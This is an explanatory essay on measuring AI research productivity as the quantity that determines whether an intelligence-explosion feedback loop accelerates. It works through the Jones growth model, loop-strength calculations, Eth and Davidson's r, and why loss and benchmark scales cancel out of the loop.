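# AI research productivity as the capability measure for intelligence-explosion feedback

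## The feedback loop and the terms used to describe it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, so that each gain in capability brings the next one sooner. Whether this process can start depends on how much a more capable system speeds up the research that produces its successor. Developers usually track capability with measures such as a model's training loss or its scores on standard tests. Another possible measure is AI research productivity, which is the factor by which using a given AI system multiplies research effort while the people and the computing power ("compute") stay the same. Research effort here means the combined input of people, AI systems and experimental compute, treated as one quantity.

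### What AI research consists of

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI R&D into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a change to the training method or a guess about why a model behaves oddly, and decide which ones to pursue. They then design an experiment, which largely means writing and debugging code and putting together a dataset. Next, they run the experiment. A small one may only need to be started, but a large training run uses many machines, and somebody has to watch it for signs of failure and step in if needed. Finally, they analyse the results, which gives them new ideas.

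AI systems help with all four stages, though unevenly. Coding agents, programs that write and correct code with little supervision, have made large gains on the code-writing part of experiment design. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment on choosing ideas by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. There is little data on how well AI can manage a large training run. This unevenness limits the total gain. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

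Besides people, the main input is compute, which has three uses. Training compute goes into the run that produces the finished model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs, whose models are not released. Inference compute goes into running finished models, including those that work as coding agents inside the company. Data is a further input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 per cent into experiments. The paper reports no public figures for the share of research spending that goes on inference. The large share for experiments matters to the feedback loop because an AI system with good ideas still needs compute to test them.

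### Measures of progress

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its training loss measures how far off those predictions are, and lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

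Unlike these numbers, which describe a finished model, algorithmic efficiency describes the methods used to produce it. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so if the necessary compute falls by half, algorithmic efficiency doubles. One convenient fixed level is the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a new model to that loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. (They report the fall in training time, which is equivalent on unchanged hardware.) They regard this as a simple version of the measure. A fuller one would also count what models can do beyond predicting text, and would allow for methods whose benefit depends on the size of the training run.

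In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Suppose a laboratory adds 10 per cent to its research staff, changes nothing else, and finds 5 per cent more improvements a year. The elasticity of improvements to staff is then about 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 over a wider range, the laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its output.

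Elasticities are useful here because the feedback loop is a chain of such responses. A more capable AI system raises research effort, which yields better algorithms. With these, the same training compute produces a more capable system, and research effort rises again. Multiplying the elasticities along the chain gives the strength of the whole loop.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

The idea of the loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

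The weak point in the argument for an intelligence explosion is the assumption that intelligence will grow explosively if each machine can design a better one. The gains may shrink at each step. Suppose people build a machine that is 10 units better than they are on some scale, and each later machine adds half the gain of the one before it. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never total more than 20. To rule this out, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) added an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

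Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats that premise as the open question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. With k below 1, the reaction levels off. The Chicago reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from the analogy, since AI systems need not resemble uranium, and that nobody understands how hard intelligence is to improve as well as Fermi understood neutrons. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why Good's "unquestionably" could fail: ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the loop may run short of an input that better AI does not supply.

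Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the loop into a formula:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how little it gains from a given effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought optimization power would rise once AI reached human level, first because people would invest more and later because the AI would do most of the work itself. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would likely take minutes to years, although he did not rule out decades.

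*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses simple algebra to show how much the growth of intelligence depends on recalcitrance. It assumes that effort consists of a fixed outside contribution plus a part proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear over time, because a system twice as intelligent puts twice the effort into a problem twice as hard and gains no more per year than before. Benthall goes too far in writing that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom's book by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Bostrom saying that recalcitrance could not stay constant as a system neared the physical limits of computation. But the algebra still holds, and rising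 recalcitrance plays little part in Bostrom's forecast.

Benthall also objects that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, and this is the more damaging point. Without units, the formula fits any history, because one can always measure progress on some scale, divide the effort by it, and call the result recalcitrance. The reading-group guide marks the equation as "true by definition". Worse, the choice of scale can determine whether growth counts as explosive. Suppose four successive AI systems, built a year apart, score 100, 110, 120 and 130 on some index. Progress on the index is steady. But if every 10 points doubles the amount of research a system can do, the systems' relative research capacities are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and growth is exponential.

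MIRI replies that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only" and knew that a single number for intelligence was a simplification. This is a fair reading of the book, since Bostrom himself remarked that we would have no idea what a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 could actually do. Bostrom was therefore not confused, but MIRI's reply does not provide a quantity we could measure to find out whether the loop will run away.

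Readers of the book noticed this difficulty early. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, one asked whether a computer is twice as smart if it extracts twice as many square roots in the same time, or whether it is smarter by a constant amount if it forecasts the weather a few days further ahead. Another proposed measuring productivity instead of intelligence. A third objected that economic value is a poor measure of a mind. That objection is fair if the aim is to define intelligence, but studying the feedback loop only requires measuring how much a system contributes to the next round of AI research, which is much narrower.

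The reading-group guide gives an example of how much a product's improvement can differ from the speedup it gives its developer. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching the web, so the company saves about 0.05 per cent of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but the gain that feeds back is 0.05 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

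### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Most writers now call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from Good onwards. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has published a note that sorts users of the phrase by how demanding their definitions are.

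Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk according to METR, use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. By this definition, it is already happening, since AI companies write code with their own models. The definition is also very broad. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement, and that Google's faster search engine would qualify.

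Others reserve the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for full automation of AI research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) use it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and they add that no such system exists yet. Clark has since called this the "maximalist" version, in contrast to a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories merely see their productivity compound. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. The easy form is enough to fully automate AI research and close the feedback loop, even though no system rewrites itself.

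Automation also comes in degrees. Ajeya Cotra (2026) distinguishes three points: when AI systems can just barely keep a field going without people, when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing all the people, and when the field would do better without people. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish what AI could do from what companies let it do. They call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, even if companies still employ the humans.

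The third meaning is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay constant. In economists' growth models, this requires a loop strength above 1. Cunningham and colleagues prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration can be milder than that, and it can end, for instance when a set of algorithms nears its natural limit.

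Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. A company might automate all its research and speed up greatly, then slow down again because each new idea takes more effort than the last. Or people might still do part of the work while AI improves at the rest fast enough for progress to keep accelerating with the same number of staff. Faster progress alone also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A company that triples its researchers and chips will probably advance faster even if its models contribute nothing.

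## Why loss and benchmark scores do not determine the strength of the feedback

Capability links better algorithms to greater research effort in the feedback loop, but the scores developers already use to measure it do not determine how strong the loop is. The speed at which a score rises depends on the choice of scale, which has no effect on the loop's strength. Someone who expects progress to fizzle out can point to training loss, which falls more slowly with each addition of compute, while someone who expects an explosion can point to a measure that grows exponentially, even though both may be describing the same models.

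### Scores without a natural unit

A test score shows who is probably better, but not by how much. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, remarks that a person who gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test is not 50 per cent better at maths than a person who gets four. By contrast, a runner who covers 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes the same complaint about plotting benchmark scores over time and then looking for speed-ups or comparing slopes. These comparisons mean very little unless the scores have natural units, and most do not.

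Combining many benchmarks does not supply the missing unit. The ECI rests on a statistical model from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50 per cent. The predicted scores depend on C and D only through their difference, so adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change them. Doubling every C and D while halving the slopes doesn't change them either.

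Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published index uses another convention, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The percentage gain from one model to another depends on the convention. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, it is 15 per cent on the published index but between 35 and 46 per cent on the original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97.

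Moving the ECI's zero or stretching its scale preserves the relative size of gaps between scores. Epoch AI treats the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the relative size of the gaps depends on which curve is chosen to link capability to benchmark scores. With the standard S-curve and a slope of 1, going from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27 to 88 per cent counts as three. Other curves can fit the data just as well. If each benchmark may have its own curve, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any relabelling that keeps that order is as good as the ECI. Lewis grants that swapping one reasonable curve for another would leave the broad trend much the same, so the index is still meaningful. But the way it is constructed does not ensure that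 equal increases are equally useful to a research laboratory.

Relabelling can make steady progress look explosive, as with Bostrom's formula, and it can also turn diminishing returns into rising ones. Suppose an index rises by one step every time research effort doubles. Efforts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 then produce systems that score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Returns are diminishing, because each step takes twice as much additional effort as the one before. If we replace each score with 2 raised to that score, the same systems get 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is proportional to effort, so returns are constant. If we use 4 instead of 2, the same systems get 1, 4, 16 and 64, and returns are rising.

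Two of the most popular measures of AI progress differ in just this way. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues find that it is roughly exponential in their capability score:

*time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)*

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, fairly steadily, which by the formula multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 a year. Lewis shows that it would be odd to treat the horizon itself as the amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so a single version update would be a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5.

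Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a reason why measures of the same models can diverge so much. Take a task with many steps, and a model that gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake. The length of task it completes half the time is

*H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)*

This comes to about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5 per cent, and 277 at 99.75 per cent. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, but both double the length of the task.

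The formula is a simplification because it treats accuracy per step as constant. In their own experiments, they gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, so a benchmark made of single steps would have shown almost no difference between them, yet the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns.

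### One increase in compute on three scales

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss is proportional to its training compute raised to a power of about −0.05. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. The exponent applies to the models and data of that time and serves here only as an illustration.

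Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold (a factor of 2.72) of compute. A tenfold increase is 2.3 e-folds, so it adds about 15 points.

An 11 per cent cut in loss or a gain of 15 points on the index does not determine the strength of the feedback loop, because neither number measures how much more research people get done with the better model. That depends on the productivity gain per capability point, which is the percentage rise in research effort that comes with one more point on the index. A 15-point gain multiplies research productivity by 1.35 if each point adds 2 per cent, and by 3.7 if each adds slightly over 9 per cent. Both percentages are assumptions, although the higher one is close to a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues.

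The table below repeats the tenfold increase three times. The productivity columns give multiples of the starting level, based on the assumption that each point raises productivity by the same percentage throughout, which may not be true.

| Training compute | Loss (start = 100) | ECI points gained | Productivity at 2 per cent a point | Productivity at about 9 per cent a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
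| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 89 | 15 | 1.35 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 79 | 30 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 45 | 2.4 | 49 |

With each step down the table, loss falls by less, the ECI rises by the same amount, and productivity rises by more, so the same four training runs can show diminishing, constant or increasing gains depending on the measure. The two right-hand columns show a more serious problem. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies productivity by 2.4 in one and by 49 in the other, yet the loss and the ECI are identical. A laboratory could not tell which column it was in from its loss curve and benchmark scores, however carefully it measured them.

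### How the index cancels

The loop needs the response of research effort to algorithmic efficiency. Write R for research effort, A for algorithmic efficiency and I for the score on some capability index. The chain rule of calculus splits the response into two factors:

*d ln R / d ln A = (d ln R / dI) × (dI / d ln A)*

The factor d ln R / dI is the productivity gain per point, and dI / d ln A is the number of points gained per e-fold of algorithmic efficiency, so the unit cancels when we multiply them.

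Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms and training compute affect capability only through their product. Under that assumption, an e-fold improvement in algorithms adds the same 6.5 points as an e-fold increase in compute. If each point raises research effort by 2 per cent, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 0.13 per cent, a response of 0.13. At about 9 per cent a point, the response is 0.56. If Epoch AI made every point half as large, an e-fold improvement would add 13 points instead of 6.5, but each point would raise research effort by half as much, so the response would still be 0.13 or 0.56.

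Rescaling the capability index nonlinearly doesn't change the strength of the feedback either. If a new index J is a smooth increasing function f of the old one, the points gained are multiplied by the slope of f and the productivity gain per point is divided by it, so the two changes cancel. Loss can also serve as the index. A 1 per cent rise in compute, or in algorithmic efficiency, cuts loss by about 0.05 per cent. For the same two cases, each 1 per cent cut in loss must then raise research effort by about 2.6 per cent or 11 per cent, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.13 and 0.56 again. The small exponent on loss is therefore not evidence of weak feedback unless we already know that a 1 per cent cut in loss adds little to research effort.

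Cunningham and colleagues state in a footnote that the size of each elasticity depends on how one scales capability, but their product does not. They also treat research effort as an index, since there is no natural way to add researchers to chips. Any change in that index's returns to scale has the opposite effect on the return to research, the remaining factor of the loop. The loop begins and ends with algorithmic efficiency, which is measured in a real unit, compute.

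A laboratory could in principle measure the feedback without capability scores by training one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, using equal compute, and comparing how much research its staff complete with each. Nobody has such a comparison, so researchers multiply slopes from two separate studies, one for the capability points gained from better methods and one for the research output gained per point. The capability index cancels only if the points are equivalent in both studies, gained by similar models over a similar range. A point gained from more pretraining may not help researchers as much as one gained from training on coding tasks.

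### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In a 2013 report that is an early statement of the problem, Yudkowsky asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional cognitive work one gets back after investing cognitive work in faster computers, larger brains or better algorithms. He defines intelligence roughly as the ability to hit narrow targets efficiently across many domains, but he doubts that this definition suits the question. He suggests that it may be wiser to analyze an intelligence explosion in terms of growth in quantities closer to what we can observe.

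One position he sets out is the "intelligence fizzle", whose defenders say that most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance. In chess, for example, multiplying a program's computing power by a constant factor lets it search a fixed number of moves deeper, which seems to add a fixed amount to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. An AI that invests work w in itself therefore gains log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it reaches log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon stops growing.

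The conclusion depends on an assumption about productivity, because writing w + log(w) treats each point of performance as worth one more unit of work. Suppose 1,024 units of work produce 10 points of performance, one for each doubling. If each point adds one unit of work, the next round has 1,034 units and reaches 10.01 points, and performance barely rises after that. If each point instead raises the amount of work by 10 per cent, performance climbs to about 11.6 points and stops there. If each point doubles the amount of work, performance rises to 20 points, then 30, then 40, and keeps rising. The returns to work are logarithmic in all three cases. The outcome depends on the points gained per doubling of work multiplied by the doublings of work gained per point, which is the product from the chain rule in a different setting.

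Yudkowsky similarly argues that a trend recorded while researchers worked at a constant speed can't be used to predict what happens once their speed changes. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power continued along the same line after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that the superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought the trend reflects how quickly engineers of a certain ability overcome the difficulties, so faster engineers ought to produce a faster trend. If chips double in speed every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on the chips, the next doublings take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the whole series, including the first 18 months, fits into 36 months. Yudkowsky uses this calculation to illustrate his argument and doesn't trust it as a forecast.

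Yudkowsky also raises a fair objection on the sceptic's behalf, that anyone can count transistors but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge". The same objection applies to AI research productivity, which is much harder to observe than a benchmark score. He answers that if researchers thought a million times faster, few people would still expect the next generation of chips to take them a year and a half. This shows that researchers' speed matters, but not how much.

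Yudkowsky discusses returns, but the explicit argument about scales came later, in two parts. Vaintrob and Lewis explain why capability scores have no unit, but do not apply this to a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues write out the loop and note that it does not depend on how capability is scaled.

### Objections

Loss could still be a good guide to research productivity. If productivity rises reliably as loss falls, a laboratory can predict its productivity from its loss, which is far easier to measure. Some indirect evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published time horizons, fitted a line relating their own capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 per cent of them, and tested it on the rest. The score explained 85 per cent of the variation. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62 per cent among the 18 that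 had enough data, and using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all.

Capability measures clearly move together, but a time horizon is itself a test result, so its correlation with other measures only shows that one score predicts another. Even a high correlation doesn't show how much research productivity changes as a score improves, which is what the feedback loop depends on. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is measurable in real units and correlates weakly with intelligence, although nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast makes a person twice as clever. Converting loss into productivity requires measuring productivity at several levels of loss and then assuming that the relation stays the same. It may change, since Cunningham and colleagues believe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much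 more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If they are right, loss can serve as an early indicator between measurements of productivity, but it cannot replace them.

Research productivity isn't a single number either. AI systems help with some stages of research much more than with others, and two laboratories may get very different amounts of use out of the same system. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, one more ECI point has the same effect as running between 16 and 35 per cent more copies of the AI. The gain in total research effort is smaller and depends on how much of the research budget goes on running AI systems. If a laboratory spends 10 per cent of its budget on this, a point adds roughly 1.5 to 3 per cent to its research effort. If it spends 40 per cent, a point adds 6 to 12 per cent. (The budget shares are invented, since companies do not publish them.) The two laboratories could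 be in different columns of the table above while using the same AI system.

This objection is correct, and it limits what any single productivity figure can show. But it also applies to the ECI, which averages over many tasks with weights that have nothing to do with research. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Two models with equal ECI scores can therefore differ in how much they help a programmer. The feedback at a given laboratory depends on its own mix of tasks, people and chips, so the productivity average should be weighted by that mix. Such an average is awkward to report because it varies between laboratories and changes as they reorganise their work, but economists use price indices despite similar difficulties.

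The third difficulty is harder to remove. The choice of scale cancels out in the middle of the chain, but a claim about acceleration also needs a measure of output at the end, and the result depends on the scale of that measure. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year while compute and staff stay constant. Its growth rate is constant, but its absolute gains get larger every year. On the slopes used above, the ECI rises by about 7 points a year, and loss falls by about 5 per cent a year, so the absolute drop in loss gets smaller. Progress is therefore speeding up if measured by absolute gains in efficiency, steady if measured by efficiency's growth rate or the ECI, and slowing down if measured by the absolute drop in loss.

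Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms as a rising growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency that triples every year has a constant growth rate, so it is the borderline case, with a loop strength of exactly 1. This definition is sensible because a growth rate stays the same whether we count compute in single operations or in trillions. But someone who tracked the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency instead would call steady tripling a slowdown, because the logarithm grows by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of its total.

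For acceleration in capability, they add a further term for whether a given percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency brings a larger or smaller percentage gain in capability as algorithms improve. They put this term near zero because the ECI has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute over a very wide range. But this relies on defining capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. If capability is the ECI itself, a steady gain of 7 points a year is a shrinking percentage gain, so the term is negative. A hard ceiling on capability would also make the term negative, and algorithms could then accelerate while capability did not. This can also happen if the gains stay within narrow skills such as optimising code.

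The choice of capability measure does not affect the feedback loop, because a system gives researchers the same help however its capability is scored. But a forecast that AI capabilities will "explode" has no definite meaning until the forecaster specifies the measure.

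## How research productivity enters a model of AI progress

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback loop as two links, one from research effort to better algorithms and one from better algorithms back to research effort. Economists had worked out the first link long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of growth that could explain why economies grew at a roughly steady rate while the number of researchers kept multiplying. Applied to AI, it reads

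*dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)*

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it increases, and R is research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new improvements to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort produces them only 1.41 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

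The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as algorithms improve. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

*g = R^λ / A^β*

With constant effort, each doubling of A halves the growth rate if β is 1. If β is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If β is negative, growth speeds up even without help from AI, because each discovery makes the next ones so much easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Bloom and colleagues (2020) on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where β is clearly positive and steady growth has required more and more research.

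Algorithmic efficiency A grows at a steady rate only if R^λ, where R is research effort, rises as fast as A^β. Each 1 per cent rise in research effort then goes with a rise of λ/β per cent in efficiency, and this ratio is the return to research. During steady growth, the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, so it can be estimated without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, the return to research is 2. This method fails when growth is no longer steady, as would happen in an intelligence explosion.

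### Closing the loop

So far, research effort has come from outside the model. We now hold people and compute fixed and let effort rise only because AI systems become more capable. C is capability, and m is the percentage rise in research effort that follows a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency. In the earlier examples, m was 0.13 or 0.56.

If m is constant, R is proportional to A^m. Substituting this into the equation for growth gives

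*g = constant × A^(λm − β)*

The growth rate therefore rises with A if λm is greater than β, and falls if it is smaller. Dividing both sides of that condition by β, and splitting m into its two factors, gives a condition on one number, the loop strength G:

*G = (λ/β) × (d ln R / d ln C) × (d ln C / d ln A) > 1*

Loop strength is the return to research, multiplied by how strongly research effort responds to capability and by how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition that loop strength must meet for acceleration to sustain itself.

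AI's usefulness to researchers enters the model only through d ln R / d ln C. Loss curves and benchmark scores can help estimate only d ln C / d ln A. The return to research describes how difficult the field is, regardless of who does the work.

That last statement is an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues treat people, AI systems and experimental compute as one pool of effort so that they can apply the record of human research to research by AI. If AI systems quickly use up the easy improvements and then stop making progress where people would continue to, the historical ratio is too high for AI systems.

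### What different loop strengths imply

Since λm equals βG, the growth rate is a constant times A^(β(G−1)). If β is 1, for simplicity, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(G−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−G) times as long as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long as the one before at G = 0.7, and 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long at G = 1.2.

The table applies this to four laboratories whose first doubling takes six months.

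| Loop strength | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 | 256 years | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

At G = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series would take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first doubling. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 46 months. No real process can do this, so the elasticities must change at some point. G describes the loop at one moment, and a value above 1 today is compatible with a slowdown later.

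Feedback with a strength of 0.7 cuts the time for ten doublings from five centuries to 15 years, even though it doesn't sustain acceleration.

The exponent β affects the pace but not the threshold. With β at 0.5 and a loop strength of 0.7, progress still slows down, but more gradually, because each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last instead of 1.23.

### The r of Eth and Davidson

Much of the debate about a software intelligence explosion, meaning one that runs on a fixed stock of hardware, uses a different number, r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduce it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two systems. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers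 as the last, the second needs 6 papers, which two systems write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four systems write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 8 months. The threshold is a factor of two, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of systems writing papers.

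Outside the toy model, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is constant, the equations match the Jones model with λ = 1 and β = 1/r, so r is the return to research.

The other two factors of loop strength still apply. Eth and Davidson measure software by its effect on research. They count an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as running twice as many copies of the AI. When AI systems do all the research, a doubling of software in these units doubles research effort by definition, so m equals 1 and G equals r.

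Before full automation, r and the loop strength differ. Suppose r is 1.5, but people still do so much of the work that doubling the software raises research effort by only 30 per cent. Then m is 0.38 and the loop strength is 0.57. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore a claim about what would happen after AI took over the research, and it is consistent with a weak loop today.

Software in this sense is also a wider category than algorithmic efficiency. An improvement that lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an existing model counts fully towards r but leaves A unchanged, since A concerns only the compute needed for training. Cunningham and colleagues cover such improvements in an appendix, where they treat efficiency in running models as a second feedback loop. The sum of the two loops' contributions can exceed 1 even if the main loop's contribution is below 1.

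Eth and Davidson calculate that at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The table gives 23 per cent for a loop strength of 0.7, and the figures differ because of β. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1, which makes β equal to 1/0.7, or 1.43, and 2^(1.43 × 0.3) is 1.35. They note that the stepping-on-toes effect (λ below 1) would bring every path closer to steady exponential growth. With λ at 0.7, for example, β would be 1 and each doubling would take 23 per cent longer than the last, as in the table.

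### Level and slope

A feedback loop that slows down can still produce very fast progress for a time. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes one month once AI automates the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. In another example, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software then makes about five years' worth of progress at the present rate in the first year, about one and a half years' worth in the second, and about one year's worth in the third.

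The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. In the Jones model, it equals AI research productivity raised to the power λ, so a system that quadruples research effort doubles the pace of progress if λ is 0.5. The multiplier describes the speed of research at a given moment, while the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research effort rises as capability rises.

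The multiplier is central to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI development. The forecast lists milestones in AI's research ability. For each gap between two milestones, the forecasters estimate how long the step would take if only humans worked on the software. They then estimate the multiplier, or how much AI speeds up progress, at each end of the gap and run a simulation in which it moves gradually from one value to the other. If humans alone would need four years, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 10 on the way, the step takes between 4.8 and 9.6 months. This method needs a series of multipliers because a single one gives the pace at only one milestone and doesn't show whether the next step will be quicker.

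If the laboratory in the table with a loop strength of 0.7 gets a single tool that makes its research ten times faster, its first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. It completes ten doublings in a year and a half, while the laboratory with a loop strength of 1.2 needs almost three years. But the tool does not change the slope, so each doubling at the 0.7 laboratory still takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The 1.2 laboratory overtakes it after a little over three years, at about the thirteenth doubling. Comparing their progress multipliers in the first year would therefore have wrongly identified the 0.7 laboratory as the one with self-sustaining acceleration.

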